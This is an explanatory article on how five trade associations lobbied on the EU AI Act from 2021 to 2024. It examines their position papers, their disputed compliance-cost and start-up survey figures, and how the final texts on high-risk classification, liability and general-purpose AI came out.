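# Trade associations' lobbying on the EU AI Act, 2021–2024

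## The 2021 proposal, the five associations and their first objections

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for a larger group that lawmakers consider risky, and leaves most others unregulated. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. In between, companies, governments, civil society groups and trade associations tried to change the text. Five trade associations, which represent member companies or other associations before lawmakers, campaigned for a narrower law: DigitalEurope, CCIA Europe, BusinessEurope, Developers Alliance and Allied for Startups.

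### From proposal to law

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law of this kind. The Council, where ministers from the member states sit, and the directly elected European Parliament then each work out an amended version. Once both have a position, their negotiators meet Commission officials in a trilogue, a negotiation that settles the wording, and both bodies vote on the result. Lobbyists therefore have several texts to work on and different people to persuade at each stage. Because trilogues are closed to the public, outsiders seldom learn who proposed a particular phrase.

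The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, with an impact assessment. The Council agreed its position, known as a general approach, in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. Trilogues ended in a political agreement in December 2023. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, the Council followed in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. Most provisions were due to apply two years later. In June 2026, however, the Council gave final approval to changes that streamline some of the rules, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

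### Risk tiers, providers and users

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It banned a short list of practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. Providers could sell high-risk systems only if they met a set of requirements. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needed an outside safety check under EU law, or if its use was on the list in Annex III, which included hiring, credit and policing. A third tier carried only transparency duties. Chatbot providers, for instance, had to make sure people knew they were dealing with a machine. The proposal placed no new obligations on other systems.

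The proposal placed most obligations on the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the party that develops it and places it on the market under its own name. Providers had to manage risks, control the quality of their data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. They also needed a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. Before selling a system, they had to complete a conformity assessment to check that it met the requirements, which they could do themselves for most Annex III uses.

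The other party was the "user", which the final Act calls the deployer. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool and runs it on its customers would be a user. Users had far fewer duties than providers. They had to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance and keep its logs. A user that substantially modified a system took over the provider's duties. The Commission borrowed this division from EU product law, which makes the manufacturer responsible for a product's safety.

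### The five associations

Organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their staff and spending in a public database, the EU Transparency Register. They report the figures themselves, as totals across all subjects, so an entry does not show how much an association spent on the AI Act. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl republish the data on their website LobbyFacts.

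DigitalEurope represents the digital industry, broadly defined. In a statement rejecting the label "Big Tech", DigitalEurope (2026) counted 43 national associations and 120 corporate members, from manufacturing and healthcare as well as software. Its undated *About us* page lists 41 and 109. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple were all members in 2023, alongside European industrial firms. All corporate members pay the same fee and each member has one vote, so on the 2026 numbers those five companies would hold about 3% of the votes. That limits what they can force through in a ballot, but not necessarily how much they contribute to drafting.

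DigitalEurope's *Budget 2025 memorandum* (2024) forecast an income of €8.29 million for 2024, including €6.41 million from membership fees. These figures cover the whole organisation, including projects on subjects such as digital skills, so they do not measure lobbying costs. In the same memorandum, DigitalEurope told members that staff bonuses now depended on how members rated its policy impact. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl used register data to place DigitalEurope among the ten biggest lobby spenders in the digital sector, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels claims report*.

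BusinessEurope brings together national business federations and speaks for employers in every sector. It declared lobbying costs of €6.0 million to €6.5 million for 2023 and 31 full-time lobbyists, according to LobbyFacts' *BUSINESSEUROPE* (2024). AI was one of dozens of files for these lobbyists, who also work on trade, tax and employment law. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Brussels' most powerful lobbyist?* describes how, in the years before the AI Act, individual companies could pay to join BusinessEurope's Corporate Advisory and Support Group, whose benefits included meetings with commissioners.

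CCIA Europe is the Brussels office of the Washington-based Computer & Communications Industry Association. Amazon, Google and Meta were members during the negotiations. It declared lobbying costs of €400,000 to €499,999, with four full-time lobbyists. BusinessEurope declared far higher costs, but the CCIA figure in LobbyFacts' *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)* dates from 2018, three years before the proposal.

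Developers Alliance, also American, says it gives app developers a collective voice. Its members also include platforms, device makers and telecoms carriers. Around September 2021 it declared the equivalent of 1.25 full-time lobbyists but gave no cost figure, according to LobbyFacts' *Application Developers Alliance (Developers Alliance)*.

Allied for Startups is a network of national start-up associations. Its publication *Shaping policy, empowering innovation* says the network grew from 14 members to more than 40 in about a decade. Large technology companies have sponsored the network, and critics say it speaks for them. Corporate Europe Observatory (2023) complained more broadly that groups claiming to represent small firms, start-ups and developers often depend heavily on Big Tech money and repeat Big Tech's positions.

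The associations' memberships overlap. A company such as Google could lobby under its own name, through DigitalEurope and through CCIA Europe, so a lawmaker who received three similar papers had not necessarily heard from three separate interests. Agreement between the associations is therefore weaker evidence of broad business opinion than it appears. However, DigitalEurope's national associations and BusinessEurope's federations do represent many firms with no stake in selling AI models.

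### The first position papers

DigitalEurope (2021) published its initial findings on 10 August, less than four months after the proposal. BusinessEurope set out its view in a position paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)*. Both welcomed the risk-based approach but wanted a more precise high-risk list, and neither opposed having a law.

Their first shared objection concerned the definition of AI. The Commission had attached a list of techniques that counted as AI, which included logic-based methods, statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation as well as machine learning. DigitalEurope pointed out that much ordinary software uses such methods. It suggested covering only techniques that might pose a high risk, for instance because they keep evolving. BusinessEurope preferred the definition of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an earlier advisory body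 to the Commission. That definition centred on systems that display intelligent behaviour and act with some autonomy. DigitalEurope had taken part in the group's work.

The final definition is narrower. Article 3 of the Act describes a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The list of techniques is gone, although logic-based systems can still qualify if they infer in this sense. The wording closely follows that of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. In October 2023, DigitalEurope's *AI Act trilogues* (2023) asked for something similar, urging negotiators to combine the Council's and Parliament's texts and align them with the OECD's. But both institutions had already moved in that direction, and governments had their own reason to want a definition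 that other countries shared, so the resemblance does not show that the associations caused the change.

DigitalEurope's second objection was to the data requirement. The proposal required the datasets behind a high-risk system to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The association called this almost impossible. It argued that what counts as representative depends on where and when someone uses the system, and that no recognised method existed for proving that a dataset was complete. It added that developers sometimes need flawed data to train a system to handle the messy inputs it will meet in practice.

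The final text of Article 10 replaced an absolute standard for data with a duty of effort. Data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the system's purpose. The Council had added "to the best extent possible" in its 2022 general approach, and Parliament's version also dropped the demand for perfection. The objection to the absolute standard was strong on its merits, since hardly any large dataset is free of errors, and lawmakers could have reached the same conclusion without lobbyists.

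The associations got less of what they wanted on the division of duties. DigitalEurope argued that a provider cannot foresee every use of its system or know what data a customer will later feed into it, and that in practice only the user can manage many of the obligations. It wanted companies to be free to divide responsibilities by contract. BusinessEurope likewise asked lawmakers to give each duty to the party able to ensure compliance. The argument is somewhat persuasive for software that customers retrain, but less so for a finished product whose design only the provider understands. These changes would also have moved costs from firms that sell AI to firms that buy it, and both associations had members of each kind.

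The final Act kept the main responsibility with providers but added duties for deployers. Public bodies and some private firms must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems. In its October 2023 paper, DigitalEurope still wanted responsibilities to go to whoever could best ensure compliance, but it called Parliament's proposed assessment for deployers duplicative and asked negotiators to reject it.

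Both associations also wanted stronger rules on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under an authority's supervision. The proposal allowed member states to set up sandboxes but did not require them to. BusinessEurope asked for an obligation, and DigitalEurope called the voluntary scheme too timid. The final Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox.

### The €300,000 claim

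In its August 2021 paper, DigitalEurope predicted "extremely high" compliance costs, which would recur because providers must monitor their systems and reassess them after substantial changes. In *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance*, a joint statement of 23 November 2023, DigitalEurope and 32 national associations wrote that a firm of 50 employees could face costs of "well over €300,000" for placing a single AI-enabled product on the market. They attributed this figure to "the Commission's own data".

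Their footnote cites page 153 of the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. The Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone carried out the study for the Commission in late 2020. For a 50-person firm with no quality management system, they estimated a cost of €216,000 to €319,000 for one product in the first year, so only the top of the range exceeds €300,000.

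The estimate began with a single expert, a health-software specialist at Philips, who described a company of 100 people launching one medical device. Of the 11 respondents at a workshop, six thought the resulting figures the most realistic. To scale them down, the researchers treated about half of the set-up and audit costs as fixed and let the rest vary with staff numbers:

total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (employees ÷ 100)

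The yearly costs are €71,400 regardless of the firm's size. This includes €9,000 for an annual audit and €62,400 for one full-time employee to oversee compliance. The rest of each first-year total is a one-off cost.

| Firm of 50 employees, one product | First-year total | One-off part | Yearly part |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality management system | €216,000–319,000 | about €144,000–247,000 | €71,400 |
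| System already in place | €159,000–202,000 | about €88,000–131,000 | €71,400 |

The lower row may still be too high. It includes the €62,400 salary for oversight work, although the researchers wrote that this work is indistinguishable from business as usual for firms with an existing system. Without that salary, the first-year range falls to roughly €97,000 to €140,000. The calculation also assumes outside audits and reviews, although the proposal let most Annex III providers assess themselves. These audits and reviews account for about €60,000 to €88,000 of the total in the upper row.

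More seriously, the joint statement left out that these costs fall on providers of high-risk systems. Its sentence about the 50-person firm mentions only an "AI-enabled product". The researchers assumed that about 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. DigitalEurope had cited that assumption in its own paper five weeks earlier, with the caveat that the share would be far higher in medical technology. A small firm that sells an AI tool outside the high-risk categories, or only uses one, would not face these costs. *AI Act*, from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, reports that the Commission's own test of the effects on small and medium-sized enterprises found that the Act would leave most of them unaffected.

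CEPS had already objected to a similar claim. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said that a small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000, a figure that Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* drew from the same research. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) suggested that the think tank had added the top set-up estimate of €330,000 to the yearly €71,400. Those are the figures for a company of 100, not 50. CEPS conceded that the costs were "relevant", especially for smaller firms, but stressed that a company bears them in full only if it has no quality management system to begin with, and that only providers of high-risk systems need one. Both points also apply to DigitalEurope's statement two years later, which left out the think tank's qualifiers "high-risk" and "up to".

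The number of firms that would have to build a quality management system from nothing was disputed. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) recounts that Commission staff left quality management out of the official impact assessment because, they said, most companies making AI already had such systems and counting the cost would be "misleading". That assumption may not hold for small software companies. According to the European Commission study, many of them were facing certification for the first time under the EU's medical device rules, and the upfront cost could keep smaller firms out of the market. Most experts at the workshop also considered the study's labour rate of €32 an hour too low for AI specialists, and the researchers did not estimate the cost of delayed market entry. For a firm without a quality management system, three years of compliance would cost more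 than €350,000 even on the low estimate. DigitalEurope could have defended a figure above €300,000 on that basis for a small provider of a high-risk system, but its statement did not specify the period or the kind of product.

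## The high-risk list and the liability rules, 2021–2024

Much of the associations' lobbying concerned Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, because the compliance costs they complained about arise only for those systems. The main dispute was whether every system listed in Annex III should count as high-risk.

Two hypothetical recruitment tools show how much depended on the wording. One reads CVs and ranks applicants by how well they seem to suit a job. The other sorts applications into folders by vacancy and file type, without judging the applicants.

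### Article 6 from 2021 to 2023

The Commission's 2021 list covered the screening and filtering of job applications, so the ranking tool was clearly high-risk. The filing tool probably was too, because the proposal had no exception for minor tasks.

DigitalEurope supported a detailed list but found parts of it too loose. In August 2021 it warned that the entry on managing critical infrastructure could cover ordinary office management software. It asked for more concretely defined uses and for robust evidence before anyone added new ones. BusinessEurope wanted the Act to cover high-risk applications only where lawmakers had demonstrated a clear gap in existing rules. It also asked for objective criteria to separate the listed uses by their actual risk.

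The Council's general approach of December 2022 introduced an exception from high-risk status for listed systems whose output was "purely accessory" to the decision in question and unlikely to lead to a significant risk. The exception would have covered the filing tool but not the ranking tool, since an employer uses the ranking to choose whom to interview.

Under Parliament's version of June 2023, a listed system was high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, judged by the severity, intensity, probability and duration of the effects and by whom they could affect. A provider that thought its system fell below this threshold had to notify a national authority, which had three months to object. The provider of the filing tool could expect no objection, but the provider of the ranking tool would have had to argue that helping to decide who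 gets a job poses no significant risk to anyone's rights.

Both changes pleased the associations. CCIA Europe called the two approaches complementary in *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (July 2023) and asked negotiators to keep both, along with Commission guidelines on specific cases. DigitalEurope preferred Parliament's test but proposed in October to add a second condition. A system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk and either made decisions autonomously or directly informed them, in a way that materially influenced the decision and reduced a person's autonomy in making it.

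A system would have been high-risk only if it met both conditions. The ranking tool meets the first, but its provider could argue that it fails the second because a recruiter who still reads every CV keeps full autonomy. Employers can easily have a person sign off on each decision, and people who sign off on rankings often follow them, so the second condition could have exempted tools that do influence who gets hired.

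### Who checks the provider's judgement

The associations supported letting providers assess their own systems but opposed requiring them to notify an authority. CCIA Europe argued that EU product safety law requires prior authorisation only for exceptional risks, such as those posed by medicines, and that the threat of large fines already gave providers a reason to classify their systems correctly. It wanted notification to be voluntary. DigitalEurope proposed that providers document their assessment and show it to authorities on request.

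Both also argued that authorities would be overloaded. DigitalEurope predicted "hundreds of notifications per month" and delays of up to 12 months if authorities objected simply to gain time. It based this on the Commission's assumption that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, but gave no figure for how many systems enter the market or how many providers would seek an exemption. It also did not specify whether the hundreds would go to one authority or to all of them together. The comparison with prior authorisation was also imperfect, because Parliament's text let a provider start selling before the three months were up, though it risked a fine if it had misclassified the system.

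In September 2023, 118 civil society organisations, including the consumer federation BEUC and Corporate Europe Observatory, signed Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023). They opposed any self-assessment and wanted the Commission's automatic rule back, mainly because self-assessment let a company decide for itself whether the law applied to it. They also expected member states to interpret the test differently and careless developers to gain an advantage over responsible ones.

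The signatories also argued that national authorities lacked the resources to monitor these self-assessments. Industry had used the same staff shortage to argue against notification. The worry was plausible in both cases, but authorities would at least have known from notifications which systems to look at. Without notification, an authority has to know that a system exists and suspect a problem before it asks for documents.

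In *Preparation for the trilogue*, a Council of the European Union note of 25 September 2023, the Spanish Presidency suggested a compromise in which listed systems would be high-risk by default, but providers could exempt a system by assessing it against three criteria. Providers that did so would have to keep documentation, register the system in a database and accept random checks. According to the Presidency, Parliament wanted to modify the criteria to give providers more flexibility, which put it closer to industry on this point than the Council was.

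Negotiators failed to agree at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, according to a later note from the Council of the European Union. On 13 October, Parliament's Legal Service, which had no commercial interest in the outcome, criticised the compromise. *Byte by byte*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes its lawyers as writing that the text "leaves wide room to producers to decide autonomously" whether their systems are high-risk, which they thought contrary to the Act's general aim. The group called this a legal opinion, but Parliament's staff later clarified that it was an informal "non-paper" and that the Legal Service had issued no formal opinion. Their correspondence was published as Schmalenberger's *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'* (2023).

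Parliament's lead negotiators revised the text but kept the filter, according to Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act*. Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) reported on 26 October that all three institutions had agreed on wording for Article 6.

### The final filter

Under the final Article 6, a system on the Annex III list is high-risk unless it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify for this exemption, it must do one of four things:

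- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

None of these exemptions covers a system that profiles people by automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The ranking tool does this, so it is always high-risk, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The filing tool performs a narrow procedural task. Its provider must document the assessment before putting the tool on the market, register the tool in an EU database and hand over the documentation if an authority asks. An authority that disagrees can reclassify the system and fine a provider that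 misclassified it to avoid the rules.

| Version | Ranking tool | Filing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | High-risk | Probably high-risk |
| Council, 2022 | High-risk, because the ranking shapes the decision | Exempt as "purely accessory" |
| Parliament, 2023 | High-risk, unless the authority accepts that it poses no significant risk | Exempt after notification |
| DigitalEurope's proposal, 2023 | High-risk only if it also reduces the recruiter's autonomy | Not high-risk |
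| Final Act, 2024 | Always high-risk, because it profiles applicants | Exempt, but documented and registered |

DigitalEurope got part of what it wanted. Mandatory notification was dropped, authorities see the documentation on request, and influence on a decision became part of the test. But high-risk status is the default, providers must fit their systems into one of four categories to avoid it, and the profiling rule denies ranking tools the exemption that DigitalEurope's second condition would have allowed. The Act also requires registration, which the association had not asked for.

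DigitalEurope published its request for documentation on 16 October 2023, three weeks after the Presidency had proposed the same thing, so that paper cannot have been the origin of the idea. Industry may have suggested it earlier. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft, a DigitalEurope member, had also asked for internal assessments that authorities could see on request. The Observatory treats the filter as a "major win for Big Tech". Its documents show that companies wanted this outcome, but not who persuaded the Council to propose the first exception in 2022.

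How much the filter exempts depends on interpretation. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* and invited comments until 23 July. The law firm Freshfields notes that under the draft a provider cannot avoid high-risk status by splitting a system into parts. A company that sold the filing and ranking tools as one recruitment package would have to assess the whole package, unless the filing part was genuinely separable and contributed nothing to the ranking. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, warned clients in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the filter could be narrower than many of them expected.

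### Changes to the list itself

Parliament had also lengthened Annex III. One addition covered the recommender systems that very large online platforms use to choose which posts and videos users see. CCIA Europe, whose members included Google and Meta, argued that these systems only personalise content and pose no significant risk in themselves. It pointed out that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already required these platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. DigitalEurope also objected to this overlap.

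The two laws did overlap, but the Digital Services Act requires a platform to manage the risks of its whole service, whereas the AI Act would have imposed data, documentation and human oversight requirements on the recommender itself. CCIA Europe's claim that recommenders pose no significant risk was also hard to reconcile with its reliance on the Digital Services Act, which treats them as a possible source of systemic risk.

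The final high-risk list leaves out recommender systems and keeps an exception that CCIA Europe had supported for AI that detects financial fraud. It also includes two entries that the association had asked lawmakers to remove: systems intended to influence elections, and tools that allocate work according to employees' "behaviour". The association feared that the second entry would cover call centres that route calls by language or delivery services that assign jobs by location.

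The Council had wanted to exempt micro and small enterprises from the high-risk entries on credit scoring and on life and health insurance. Its Presidency then proposed dropping the exemption, since the harm to a person wrongly refused credit does not depend on the size of the company. The final list has no such exemption.

CCIA continued to criticise the list after the Act's adoption. It promoted a study by the law professor Martin Ebers, which concluded that the high-risk classification lacked adequate empirical support.

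### The 48-month request and the AI omnibus

The Commission's proposal gave companies two years to prepare. DigitalEurope called for a longer period in 2021, and in October 2023 it asked for at least 48 months. Its main reason was that companies would need harmonised standards, technical specifications they can follow to show that they comply with EU law, and nobody had written these yet. It cited the medical device rules as a precedent, since the Commission had proposed extending their transition period by at least three and a half years.

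Lawmakers refused at first. According to the European Commission, the 2024 Act set its high-risk rules to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, 24 and 36 months after the Act entered into force.

The standards were late, as DigitalEurope had warned, and many member states were slow to set up their authorities. In 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the AI omnibus, which became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in July 2026. High-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products, 40 and 48 months after August 2024. DigitalEurope therefore got the full period it asked for for products, although lawmakers gave as their reasons the late standards and missing authorities, which they could see for themselves.

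The delay also exempts more systems permanently. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply need to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that lawfully puts a ranking tool on the market before December 2027 can keep selling the same model to private employers without meeting the requirements. If the tool is intended for public authorities, its provider and users have until August 2030 to comply. In 2023, CCIA Europe called an earlier version of this rule "fair and proportionate" and asked negotiators to extend it to other kinds of AI.

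DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus* (2026), published in February, asked for a separate law to postpone the deadlines quickly, leaving time to debate larger changes. Lawmakers kept the postponement and the larger changes in one law. The association also welcomed the Commission's plan to abolish registration for systems exempted through the filter, and wanted registration requirements removed entirely. The final text still requires providers to register these systems, because lawmakers considered this "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but it shortens the form. Providers must state which of the four conditions they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system, so outsiders can see that a company has claimed an exemption without seeing its reasoning.

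### The AI Liability Directive

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but it does not compensate people whom AI harms. Parliament had earlier called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI (European Parliament, 2024). Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. In September 2022 the Commission instead proposed an AI Liability Directive that still required fault but made it easier to prove.

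The proposal would have helped claimants in two ways. First, if a company refused to hand over evidence about a high-risk system, a court could have ordered it to do so, provided the claim was plausible and the request proportionate. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care.

The other was a presumption of causality. A claimant had to show that the company was at fault, for instance by breaking the AI Act's rules on data, that this fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, and that the output led to the damage. The court would then presume that the fault had caused the output, a link that an outsider can hardly prove in a complex system. The company could rebut the presumption.

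A rejected applicant might suspect that the ranking tool marks down women. She could ask for its documentation and, if the provider refused, go to court to get it. If the documents showed that the provider had never done the check for bias in training data that the Act requires, she would not need to show how the data had lowered her score. She would still have to prove that she was rejected because of the low score.

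High-risk status therefore affected liability claims as well. Under the directive, judges could order disclosure only for high-risk systems, and the AI Act requires only the providers of those systems to draw up most of the relevant documents. For other systems, the presumption of causality applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the causal link. A provider that used the filter would have avoided disclosure orders as well as compliance costs.

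BEUC thought that the proposal did too little for consumers, because they would still have to prove fault. The trade associations' papers on the AI Act reveal little about what they wanted on compensation, which lawmakers negotiated separately. None of the 12 recommendations in CCIA Europe's 2023 paper concerns compensation. DigitalEurope did comment on two related additions by Parliament, collective redress and a right to an explanation of individual decisions, both of which are in the final Act. It warned that they should not interfere with national civil law and liability rules.

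The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement between Parliament and the Council, and it formally withdrew the proposal later that year. Axel Voss, the conservative MEP responsible for the proposal, opposed the decision. The official reason does not show how much industry pressure contributed to the deadlock or the withdrawal.

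### The revised Product Liability Directive

The second liability proposal of September 2022, a revised Product Liability Directive, was adopted in October 2024 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

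Manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one if the product violates mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, which may include those of the AI Act. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. A manufacturer that controls a product's updates remains liable for defects they introduce.

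These rules help a patient injured by faulty diagnostic software, but not the rejected applicant, because the directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss rather than discrimination or purely financial loss. Without the AI Liability Directive, she has to rely on national law and on EU equality law, which shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer once she has presented facts that suggest discrimination. The AI Act's right to an explanation may help her find such facts, since it requires an employer to explain what part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affected her. That right does not cover systems that the filter exempts from the high-risk category.

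## General-purpose AI and the foundation model dispute, 2022–2024

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so a system without one did not clearly fit. General-purpose AI (GPAI) can draft a letter, summarise a contract or help to rank job applicants, and the customer decides which. If a start-up built a CV-ranking tool on a language model rented from a larger company, the Commission's text would have made the start-up the provider of a high-risk system and given the larger company almost no duties. Bitkom (2023), Germany's digital industry association, pointed out that only recital 60, part of the explanatory introduction, mentioned suppliers of pre-trained models. Under that recital, they were expected to cooperate "as appropriate" with the firms that used their models.

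### The Council's and Parliament's texts

In November 2021 the Council's Slovenian presidency proposed leaving general-purpose AI outside the Act until someone gave it a purpose that the Act covered. France, which held the presidency in the first half of 2022, instead drafted duties for providers of general-purpose AI. The Czech presidency kept the duties but left their details to the Commission, and the Council included this version in its general approach of December 2022.

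Article 4b of that text applied the high-risk requirements to any GPAI system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Commission would first have adapted those requirements to GPAI in an implementing act, after a consultation and an impact assessment. Providers would also have had to complete a conformity assessment and give information to companies that built on their systems.

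Article 4c exempted a provider that ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith. The larger company in the example could have added that exclusion to its terms of use, but it could hardly have claimed good faith if it knew the start-up was ranking applicants.

OpenAI released ChatGPT a few days before the Council agreed its position, and Parliament was still working on its own. Parliament's version of June 2023 regulated foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Under Article 28b, their providers would have had to:

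- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with the involvement of independent experts;
- examine training data for possible bias;
- maintain appropriate performance, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life;
- reduce and measure energy use;
- set up a quality management system, register the model in an EU database and keep its technical documentation for ten years.

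Providers of generative AI models, which produce text or images, also had to guard against illegal content and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted material in their training data. These duties applied to every foundation model regardless of size or use, and a provider could not avoid them by forbidding high-risk uses.

### The campaign from September 2022 to October 2023

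The associations began lobbying on general-purpose AI while the Council was still drafting. On 27 September 2022, BSA, which represents makers of business software, led a statement by ten associations urging the EU institutions to reject the general-purpose AI proposals outright (BSA, 2022). They warned of "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI" and of damage to open-source development.

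By July 2023 the Council and Parliament had both voted for some rules, and CCIA Europe tried to combine the parts it could accept. It wanted to keep the Council's exemption for providers that prohibit high-risk uses, and to extend it to foundation models and to systems that a company uses only in its own services. It also accepted Parliament's Article 28(2), which required GPAI providers to give downstream companies documentation and technical help. Under this combination, a model developer would have had few duties beyond informing its customers. CCIA Europe opposed separate duties for foundation models, but asked that they be proportionate and technically feasible if lawmakers insisted on them.

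On 29 September 2023, CCIA Europe led 15 associations in issuing a *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation*. They asked for rules on GPAI and foundation models only in high-risk applications, and for developers to be able to forbid such uses or limit their liability for others' actions. The other four associations covered here did not sign, but four of DigitalEurope's national members did.

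One signatory of the joint statement soon joined a warning against shifting responsibility one-sidedly onto downstream companies. The German digital economy association BVDW and the small-business association BVMW issued the warning on 4 October, according to Berlinboxx's *Einigung im AI-Act* (2023). The joint statement had also asked for a "fair balance of responsibilities", but a developer that forbids high-risk uses and limits its liability leaves most of the responsibility with its customers.

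DigitalEurope criticised both the Council's and Parliament's texts in its paper of 16 October. It feared that the Council's version could eventually subject all GPAI to high-risk requirements, and it called most of Parliament's Article 28b disproportionate. It conceded that some risk management, data governance and cybersecurity were essential for foundation models, but wanted any requirements to be "high-level, indicative" and limited to risks that the model's developer controls. It also asked lawmakers to exempt foundation models released under open-source or "similarly permissive" licences. The "similarly permissive" category could have included Llama 2, which was developed by DigitalEurope member Meta and has a licence that restricts some uses.

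Allied for Startups took a relatively mild position before Parliament's vote, warning against overregulating foundation models in *Ensuring a fair and proportionate AI Act for startups*. Its letter of 23 October, *The AI Act is an opportunity to provide regulatory stability for startups*, opposed any specific provisions for foundation models or GPAI.

### Who can deal with the risks

The associations mainly argued that risk comes from how people use a model. Bitkom illustrated this most clearly with skin colour, which is highly relevant to a system that detects skin cancer but must play no part in one that assesses job applicants. Both systems could run on the same foundation model, and a developer that does not know how the model will be used cannot say whether the model's sensitivity to skin colour is a fault.

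The argument is weaker for faults that the developer has built into the model. If the rented language model has learned from its training data to rate women's CVs lower, the start-up can test for this and correct some of the results, but it cannot inspect the data or retrain the model. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* made this case on behalf of small IT firms, arguing that firms that rent a model cannot document how it was built or guarantee that its developer managed the risks properly. The Alliance also expected a few developers to supply hundreds of smaller companies, so it would cost less to have the developers meet the requirements before selling access.

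Researchers led by the AI Now Institute went further, arguing in a policy brief that companies cannot effectively reduce a model's risks at the application stage and that a standard legal disclaimer should not release the model's developer from responsibility. The first claim is too sweeping, since a company can filter outputs or have people review them. But the objection to disclaimers applied directly to Article 4c and to CCIA Europe's plan to extend it.

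The associations proposed information sharing in response. Good documentation would let the start-up learn about known weaknesses, but the developer would not have to fix them. CCIA Europe cited ChatGPT as an example to argue that content safety and transparency duties belong with the deployer of an application, not with the provider of the underlying model. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and its models, so the example has little relevance to a small firm that depends on another company's model.

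The associations argued that existing copyright law was enough. The EU's Copyright Directive allows text and data mining unless rights holders opt out. CCIA Europe added that Parliament's rule would amount to disclosing everything on the internet and could expose trade secrets. But Parliament had asked for a summary, and rights holders can hardly enforce an opt-out if they cannot find out what a company used. DigitalEurope's procedural objection, that the Commission's impact assessment had not covered rules for GPAI, was better.

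### The 45% claim

Allied for Startups wrote in its letter that 45% of start-ups considered their system to be GPAI, "making them subject to these hypothetical obligations". The figure comes from Liebl and Klein's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022). Liebl and Klein both worked for appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, and carried out the survey with AI organisations from six countries. Some of these organisations, including the German AI Association, represent AI companies.

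The survey ran from mid-October to mid-November 2022 and had 113 participants. Of these, 112 answered the question about GPAI, so the 45% represents about 50 companies. Liebl and Klein acknowledged that they had reached only part of the sector. They cited estimates of its size ranging from about 500 start-ups in three countries to 1,600 across Europe. They described no random sampling, and companies worried about the law had more reason to respond. About a third of the participants had not looked into the Act before taking part.

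The questionnaire's definition was also very broad. It covered any system able to perform "generally applicable functions" such as image recognition or translation, so a company with a simple translation tool could reasonably answer yes. The result supports CCIA Europe's complaint that the Council's text would cover even models that recognise straight lines. The survey does not show that 45% of start-ups developed foundation models, because it did not ask about them and took place seven months before Parliament adopted Article 28b.

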